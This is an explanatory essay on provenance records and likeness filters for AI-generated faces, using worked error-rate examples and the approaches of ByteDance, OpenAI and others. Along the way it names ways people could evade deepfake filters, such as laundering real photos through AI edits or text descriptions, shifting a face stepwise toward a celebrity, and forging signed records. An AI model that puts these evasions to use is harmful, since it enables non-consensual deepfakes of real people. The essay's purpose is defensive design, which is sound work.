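Even a perfect check for AI marks would not show whose face is in a picture. A company may still be tempted to approve any picture with a mark, because this would clear many invented characters with little effort.

Suppose people upload 10,000 realistic portraits to a video tool, 7,000 of invented characters and 3,000 of real people who have not consented. If a likeness filter blocks 20% of the invented characters and 95% of the real people, it wrongly blocks 1,400 portraits of invented characters and lets through 150 of real people.

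The company then lets every upload with a valid mark of AI origin skip the filter. Such marks appear on 60% of the invented characters and on 100 of the pictures of real people. The filter now wrongly blocks 20% of the 2,800 unmarked invented characters, or 560. It misses 5% of the 2,900 unmarked pictures of real people, or 145. The 100 marked pictures of real people also get through, for a total of 245.

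Some companies might accept 95 more misses in exchange for 840 fewer wrongful blocks. But anyone with a photograph of somebody else could now get it past the filter by brightening it in an AI tool that adds a mark. If 1,000 of the 3,000 pictures of real people carried a mark, the company would miss 1,100 of them.

A record of inputs removes most of this weakness. The company would let an upload skip the filter only if the record showed that a generator had made the face without a real person's picture or name. Suppose this rule sends 90 of the 100 marked pictures of real people back to the filter but misses the other 10, which were made from detailed descriptions. Suppose it also sends back 10% of the marked invented characters, because their creators started from pictures with no record.

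| What lets an upload skip the filter | Invented characters blocked (of 7,000) | Real people missed (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,400 | 150 |
| A mark of AI origin | 560 | 245 |
| A clean record of inputs | 644 | about 160 |

The record keeps 90% of the reduction in wrongful blocks and adds about 10 misses instead of 95. Brightening a photograph would no longer help, because the editing tool would list the photograph as an input. These shares are invented, and the real benefit would depend on how many creators use tools that keep such records.

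### From one company's tool to another's

Suppose a filmmaker types a description of an old lighthouse keeper into one company's image generator, downloads the portrait, crops it to the face and uploads it to another company's video tool.

Only the generator's owner can see what went into the portrait, so it has to write the record at creation. For the keeper, the record might contain the following:

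| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generator | Model, version and time |
| Inputs | Text only, no reference image, no real person's name |
| Faces | One, as a numerical template |
| Likeness check | No match among 10,000 protected people, at a false match rate of one in a million |
| Consent | Not needed |
| Signature | The generator's owner |

If the film-maker had started from an earlier picture, the record would have to link to that picture's record, and so on back to the first picture. If the first picture's origin were unknown, the later records couldn't show that the face was invented.

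A record can list every input and still not reveal that a real person was the source. Someone could have a model describe a photograph, as Kim and colleagues did to make their portraits, and then paste the description into another generator. The record would list only text.

The same can happen with voices. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) describes a test by Pan Tianhong, the founder of a tech media outlet. Pan uploaded a photograph of his face, but no voice sample, to Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The model produced audio nearly identical to his voice. It may have learned his voice from videos in its training data, which no list of a user's inputs would include.

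The generator's owner therefore also needs to check the finished face and voice against a gallery of protected people and, if possible, against the generator's training data, which outsiders usually can't search.

Checking a character once, at creation, would also help with long projects, where each new shot could otherwise produce another false match. With an approved portrait on record, the video tool only has to confirm that each new shot shows the same character. The error rate of this one-to-one comparison does not grow with the number of faces in a gallery. The tool should always compare against the original portrait, because comparing against the latest shot would let someone move the face towards a celebrity's in small steps.

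Signed metadata can carry the whole record when the film-maker downloads the portrait. Cropping the portrait may destroy the metadata, so the pixels also need a watermark with a record number that leads back to the log kept by the generator's owner. Giving each of the 180 billion items that Google has marked its own number would take 38 bits, and a working watermark would need more to correct errors after editing.

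A surviving watermark number shows which picture the crop came from, but someone could have pasted a senator's face over the keeper's and left the watermark in the background intact. The record therefore needs a template of the original face to compare with the uploaded one. A picture with several people needs a separate entry for each, because the crop may keep an invented character and remove a consenting actor, or the reverse.

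At the re-upload, the second company has to find the record and trust whoever signed it. It needs only one of four answers:

- the face is invented and passed a likeness check
- the face belongs to a real person who consented to this use
- the face belongs to a real person who did not
- unknown

The second company does not need the prompt, the film-maker's name or the template. The first company could compare the faces itself and return only the answer. If the request left out the uploader's identity, the first company would learn that someone had used the keeper in another tool, but not who.

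When the record returns "unknown", the company should run the picture through its ordinary filter. In the example above, 3,220 invented characters have no clean record. If the company refused them all, it would wrongly block more than twice as many as it would with the filter alone.

Because the filter will still make mistakes, users need a way to appeal. The company would have to tell them whether it refused their request because of a face match, missing consent or something else, and let them submit a record it had failed to find. A person should review close resemblances.

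Companies should also publish error rates. Alibaba Cloud warns users of its AI portrait service that its moderation system may filter some content in error, but a customer can't judge a service from such a warning alone. Companies should report the rates for uploads with clean records separately from those for other uploads. A combined figure could hide a growing number of deepfakes with forged records, since most uploads with clean records would be harmless.

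### ByteDance's library of approved faces

ByteDance reportedly has a system that does part of this. Its users can register an invented character or a verified real person once and then use that face in many Seedance videos.

ByteDance's own announcements confirm only some of the safeguards. *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), from its video-editing service CapCut, describes limits on making videos from pictures of real faces, along with an invisible watermark and C2PA credentials. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) lists the same watermark and credentials for the next version, but neither announcement mentions a library of approved faces.

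The evidence for the library comes from companies that offer Seedance to their own customers. Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0 Mini*, a page in a preview of the internet company's documentation, describes an option that sends reference images through ByteDance's "trusted virtual avatar asset library", for AI-made characters that face or deepfake detection would otherwise block. Two resellers, APIYI and AllToken, describe the same kind of asset number. Because these sources agree, the library very probably exists, but its rules are less certain.

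According to APIYI, ByteDance's filter examines the picture itself and doesn't rely on the user's word that AI made it, so a realistic invented face can still trigger a refusal. To avoid this, the customer uploads the portrait to the library, waits a little over ten seconds for approval and receives an asset number to use in later requests. The portrait may come from any company's generator. A similar process could have helped the British user whose Flux characters Google refused.

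It is unclear how the library determines that a face is invented. APIYI calls the process fully automatic, with "no review", while AllToken's *Portrait* describes a "style review" by Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud platform. If that review only checks whether a portrait looks AI-made, it could approve a deepfake of a private person. Approval would be better evidence that a face is invented if Volcengine also searched for real people with the same face. Neither reseller describes such a search or any check of the prompt or reference images behind a portrait.

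ComfyUI is a program that links AI tools together, and its user guide *Seedance 2.0* describes a simpler route. The user uploads an AI-made portrait directly, and ByteDance's service classifies it. If it flags the portrait as related to a protected real person, the user gets an error and must use the procedure for real people. A user whose character is invented cannot complete that procedure, because nobody exists who could pass the identity check.

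The procedure for real people, like enrolment in Sora's characters feature, requires the person to take part. According to ComfyUI, the user uploads a portrait, opens a link from ByteDance and completes a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. The user then receives a group number for the person and an asset number for the portrait. To add another photograph, the user enters the group number, and ByteDance compares the new face with the original verification. If the faces match, the person does not have to repeat the check.

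A film producer who commented on ComfyUI's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation* found this impractical. The producer argued that an actor's written permission for a project should be enough, and asked whether the actor would have to come back for every photograph with glasses or different make-up. The group number should prevent most repeat visits, though a face aged by make-up might not match. The argument about written permission is stronger, because a liveness check shows that the actor was present but not which film or scenes the actor agreed to. A contract does show this, so a good record would link the contract to the liveness check and include an end date.

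Another commenter asked whether they could verify their own face and then use a photograph of their grandmother. According to APIYI, the person in the picture must complete the check, and each new picture must match that person's face. The grandmother would therefore have to complete the check herself. If she has died, her family has no way to use her picture under this procedure.

YingTu's *Seedance 2.0 Human Face* (2026), a vendor's blog post, summarises documents from BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud business outside China. According to the post, a customer invites the actor, who confirms and passes verification before the customer uploads the material. BytePlus also has a filter that can block output resembling public figures. If the summary is right, a video can still be blocked after the face in it has been approved.

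APIYI adds that customers may use Seedance's own output from the last 30 days as a reference. The rule makes sense because ByteDance can look up the history of such output, but APIYI is the only source for the rule. Thirty days is also short, since a film-maker who returned to a character after two months would need an approved asset, which APIYI describes as permanent.

Even for one model, Seedance, the rules depend on where a customer buys access. ComfyUI sends users who want to use real faces to a liveness check. Venice asks for a one-time statement of consent when it detects a face, and still refuses recognisable public figures. AllToken denies customers access to one another's approved assets. None of these companies describes a way to use an approval with another company's model, so the lighthouse keeper could pass ByteDance's check and Google's filter would still have no record of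 it.

### A proposal for synthetic actors in Sora

In *Feature Request*, a user of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 proposed a record specifically for invented characters. The user objected that Sora 2 blocked uploads of photorealistic faces even when AI had made them, so creators couldn't keep the same actor across several scenes.

Under the proposal, a creator would make a character inside Sora and receive an identifier such as "@subject_001A". OpenAI would store pictures of the character from the front, at an angle and at full length, with the time and settings of its creation. The creator could then ask for the same character walking through a city, and Sora would use the stored pictures to keep the face and clothes consistent.

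This would meet several of the requirements. OpenAI would see all the inputs, the identifier would replace repeated uploads, and the stored pictures would allow a one-to-one comparison with each new scene. The user also wanted OpenAI to permit prompts with these identifiers automatically, because it would already have confirmed that the character was synthetic.

But a character made inside Sora can resemble a real person, since the first prompt could describe an actress in detail. A later prompt could ask Sora to make an approved character look more like her. OpenAI would need a likeness check at creation and a comparison after each scene, so it could not approve every prompt automatically.

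The proposal is also inconsistent about uploads. One part lets creators upload a "verified synthetic face", but another promises that all characters will come from OpenAI's own models. Using only OpenAI's models is safer because OpenAI would know the inputs. Allowing uploads would help people who already have a character, but OpenAI would need a record from another company to verify that the character is synthetic.

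Sora's closure shows the risk of keeping such identifiers inside one product. A creator would have lost a working actor unless OpenAI had provided a signed record that other tools accepted.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no log of what people make with it on their own computers, and a user can often remove the code that adds a watermark. A user could also write a false list of inputs, and no outside company would have seen the real one.

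Pictures from these models should start as "unknown", but a registrar could give some of them a record later. Many generators start from random noise determined by a number called a seed. With the same model, prompt, seed and settings, they produce nearly the same picture again. The film-maker could submit these details, and the registrar could run the model and compare the pictures. A match would show that the prompt could produce the keeper without a reference image.

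This would be harder for the British user's characters, because Flux had learned them from example pictures. A modified model trained on a real woman's photographs can reproduce her from a prompt that doesn't mention her, so the registrar would also need records for the training examples.

A forger could also try thousands of prompts and seeds until a picture resembled the intended victim. Nothing in the inputs would look suspicious, so only the likeness check could catch the picture. If the victim is a schoolteacher whose face is in no gallery, that check can't protect her. She could enrol in one, as creators do with YouTube's likeness detection, but a larger gallery would also produce more chance matches.

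### Forged records

Someone who steals a company's signing key can create records that look genuine. The company can cancel the key, but it then has to distinguish earlier honest records from forged ones with false dates. An independent log of when each record first appeared would make this possible. A company that signs careless or false records to attract customers is harder to deal with. Auditors could test signers by submitting pictures of consenting volunteers and checking whether the resulting records listed them.

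Forgery is especially dangerous if a clean record overrides every other check. Suppose forgers obtained clean records for 300 of the pictures of real people in the 10,000-upload example. All 300 would get through, along with 135 of the other 2,700, making 435 misses in total.

A safer rule would still run the filter on pictures with clean records, but require a much closer match before blocking them. Suppose this stricter threshold blocked 60% of the forged pictures and 1% of the invented characters with clean records. Misses would fall from 435 to 255, and wrongful blocks would rise from 644 to about 682. That would be a good trade unless forgeries turned out to be very rare.

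### Resemblance by chance

No record can show that an invented face resembles nobody. At a false match rate of one in a million, an average face would match about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. The record should therefore state what the company checked, such as the inputs and a gallery of faces, and how large that gallery was.

If a stranger later complains that the lighthouse keeper has his face, the record can help explain why. A photograph of him among the inputs would show that the film-maker used his likeness. A text prompt that fits thousands of men would suggest a coincidence, unless the generator's training data included him. This matters under laws such as California's, which apply only if someone used the likeness knowingly.

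A record showing that a face was invented doesn't settle what should happen to a film if the face resembles a real stranger's. A viewer who knows the stranger may believe that he took part in it, even if nobody copied him. An intimate picture should come down whether or not he was copied, but for an ordinary short film, a label or a small change to the face could be enough. If the face is changed, the film-maker should receive a new record for it, or each tool might flag the film again over the old complaint.

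### Cost, surveillance and control

Records could cost more than an independent film-maker can afford. APIYI says ByteDance officially charges customers without a broader agreement a six-figure sum in yuan per year for its library, which means at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). APIYI offers the library at no extra charge and benefits from the comparison, so its figure may be too high.

Storage would be a small part of that price. If each record took up 4 kilobytes, records for 180 billion items would need 720 terabytes, or 36 hard drives of 20 terabytes, before backups. Automatic checks would cost more, and appeals to human reviewers would probably cost more still. A company could limit the expense by making full records only for realistic people, since a picture of a teapot, for example, doesn't need a likeness check.

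The surveillance objection is more serious. The film producer who criticised ComfyUI's procedure asked why an actor would let an unfamiliar company hold their facial data. Someone whose facial data leaks can't replace it the way they could a password. Prompts may also be sensitive. A record number in every picture could help a government find the person who made a satirical portrait of its leader.

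The design can reduce these risks. Creators of invented characters should not have to scan their own faces. A company could delete the actor's template when the permission ends, and store the records separately from customers' accounts. AllToken lets customers delete assets and whole groups, but its guide does not specify whether ByteDance also deletes the original face scan. Even with separate storage, a court could order a company to connect a record with an account. People with good reason to fear their government might therefore still choose an open-weight model and accept the verdict "unknown".

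Large companies could also use records to keep out competitors. If Google and ByteDance each trusted only their own records, a creator would have to stay with one of them or register every character twice. A shared format would make records readable everywhere, but somebody would still have to decide whose signatures to trust. A strict list of trusted signers could exclude small companies and open-weight models, while a loose one would admit signers who approve deepfakes.

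Independent registrars could make this less one-sided if the role were open to anyone who passed the same published tests. A company that rejected a registrar's records would have to give a reason, such as a high rate of missed deepfakes in an audit. Large companies may have little reason to agree to this, because the current arrangement encourages customers to stay. Their strongest incentive might be to avoid losing customers like the Flow user who cancelled a subscription after a wrongful refusal.
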